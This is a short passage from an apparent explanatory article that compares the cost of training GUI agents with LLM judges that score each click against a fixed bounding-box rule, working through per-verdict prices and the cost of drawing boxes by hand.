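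Sun and colleagues similarly estimate that the 51,200 verdicts in a modest training run would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with a 9-billion-parameter judge they trained themselves. Judging every step multiplies the number of calls. Apple's agent trained for 336 updates with 128 attempts each, so with up to 30 steps per attempt it may have needed as many as 1.3 million step verdicts.

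A single click is cheaper to judge because the judge needs only one screenshot. A verdict that takes 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens would cost 0.8 cents at GPT-5.4's prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Scoring eight rollouts for each of 10,000 tasks would cost $640, or $2,560 with four votes per click. The box rule needs at most 320,000 numerical comparisons for the same rollouts, which a laptop can do in less than a second.

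The box rule also needs 10,000 boxes. The $640 spent on single verdicts would cover them only if each cost 6.4 cents or less, so a judge may be cheaper for a single run if people have to draw every box by hand. But later runs can reuse the boxes at no extra cost, while a judge has to score each new set of rollouts.
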